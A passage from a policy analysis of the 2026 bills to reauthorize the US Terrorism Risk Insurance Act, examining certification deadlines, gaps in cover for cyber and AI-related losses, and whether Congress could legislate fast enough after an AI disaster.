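The insurers were in a hurry even though the programme would not expire until the end of 2027, because a policy that begins in 2027 can run into 2028. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the Treasury that insurers would start excluding terrorism from some of these policies if Congress delayed. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to improve a law, but it also lets insurers warn of a shortage whenever the date approaches. Congress has missed the deadline once, when it let the act expire at the end of 2014 and renewed it twelve days later.

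The 2026 bills did little to prepare the programme for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, only extended the programme to 2034 and moved the recoupment deadlines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) went further, but mentioned neither AI nor cyberattacks. It would raise the minimum loss the Treasury could certify from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onwards, and set deadlines for certification.

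Those deadlines could matter a lot after an attack using AI. Under the House bill, the Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it. It would then normally have 90 days to decide whether to certify the attack, and could extend the review to a year after the damage. If it missed the deadline, it could never certify the attack. The deadlines would help a property owner who needed a quick answer after a bombing. But investigators may need more than a year to learn who directed a group of AI agents and why. The motive matters because the act covers only attacks meant to coerce the public or influence the government. The Treasury could gain some time by starting its review late, because the bill does not say when a review must begin.

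Even without deadlines, the act fits AI attacks poorly. Hermann summarises a 2025 GAO report that found three obstacles to certifying a cyberattack as terrorism. The attack may not be violent or dangerous enough, its purpose may be unclear, and the damage may not be in the United States. GAO suggested that any federal help with such losses might need a separate programme, with clearer conditions for payment and some requirement for better security. Attacks using AI would face the same obstacles, and accidental harm from a faulty model would not qualify.

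The act also leaves out professional liability insurance, which many firms would rely on if an AI agent gave their clients bad advice. Congress included it in 2002 but dropped it in 2005 to reduce the government's exposure, without AI agents in mind.

### Could a law that takes fourteen months keep pace with AI?

If Congress waited for an AI disaster and then took as long as it did after September 11, the technology would have changed considerably by the time the law passed. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by themselves doubles roughly every four months. Over fourteen months that would be

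2^(14/4) = about 11 times

If AI agents could do three hours of a person's work at the time of the disaster, newer ones might do more than thirty hours' worth by the time the president signed the bill. Task length is a poor measure of danger, and the trend toward longer tasks may not continue. But agents that work much longer without supervision would probably fail in new ways, and businesses would be using them for different purposes.

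How much the timing of a backstop matters depends on how the law describes the losses it covers. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 covered only attacks on behalf of foreign people or interests, because Congress was thinking about September 11. It would not have covered a similar attack by an American for a domestic cause until Congress removed the restriction in 2007. A law written after an AI disaster could repeat this mistake by covering only the type of model that had failed. A threshold based on the computing power used in training, like the one in the Illinois bill, would also become outdated if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

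Legislators could avoid some of these problems by describing the harm instead of the technology. They could cover losses above a certain size when many unrelated businesses suffer them from the same AI failure. Courts would still have to decide what counted as the same failure, but the definition would not depend on how developers built their models in a particular year. Congress could also let officials update the details. The Treasury used this kind of flexibility in December 2016, when its guidance confirmed that the terrorism programme applied to certain cyber policies, a type of insurance that hardly existed when Congress wrote the act.

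The months without cover before a backstop begins are harder to deal with than poor drafting. A fourteen-month delay would include at least one January, when many reinsurance contracts expire, and might include two. A better-drafted backstop would not help a company that had already lost its insurance in the first January.

A government can act much faster when it already has a programme to extend. After September 11, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would sharply reduce cover for harm to people on the ground from war or terrorism. Congress responded on 21 September in the law that also created the Victim Compensation Fund. The law let the government take responsibility, for the next 180 days, for an airline's liability above $100 million if terrorists attacked again. Congress also widened an aviation insurance programme dating from 1951, so officials did not have to set up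 a new one.

This was a backstop for a single industry, and it passed in ten days, compared with fourteen months for the terrorism act. It fits the hypothesis about crisis laws better than that act does, because Congress wrote it quickly and set it to expire very soon. No comparable programme for AI existed in 2026. The closest was the terrorism act, which Congress could amend to cover more attacks, but covering AI accidents would still require a new law.
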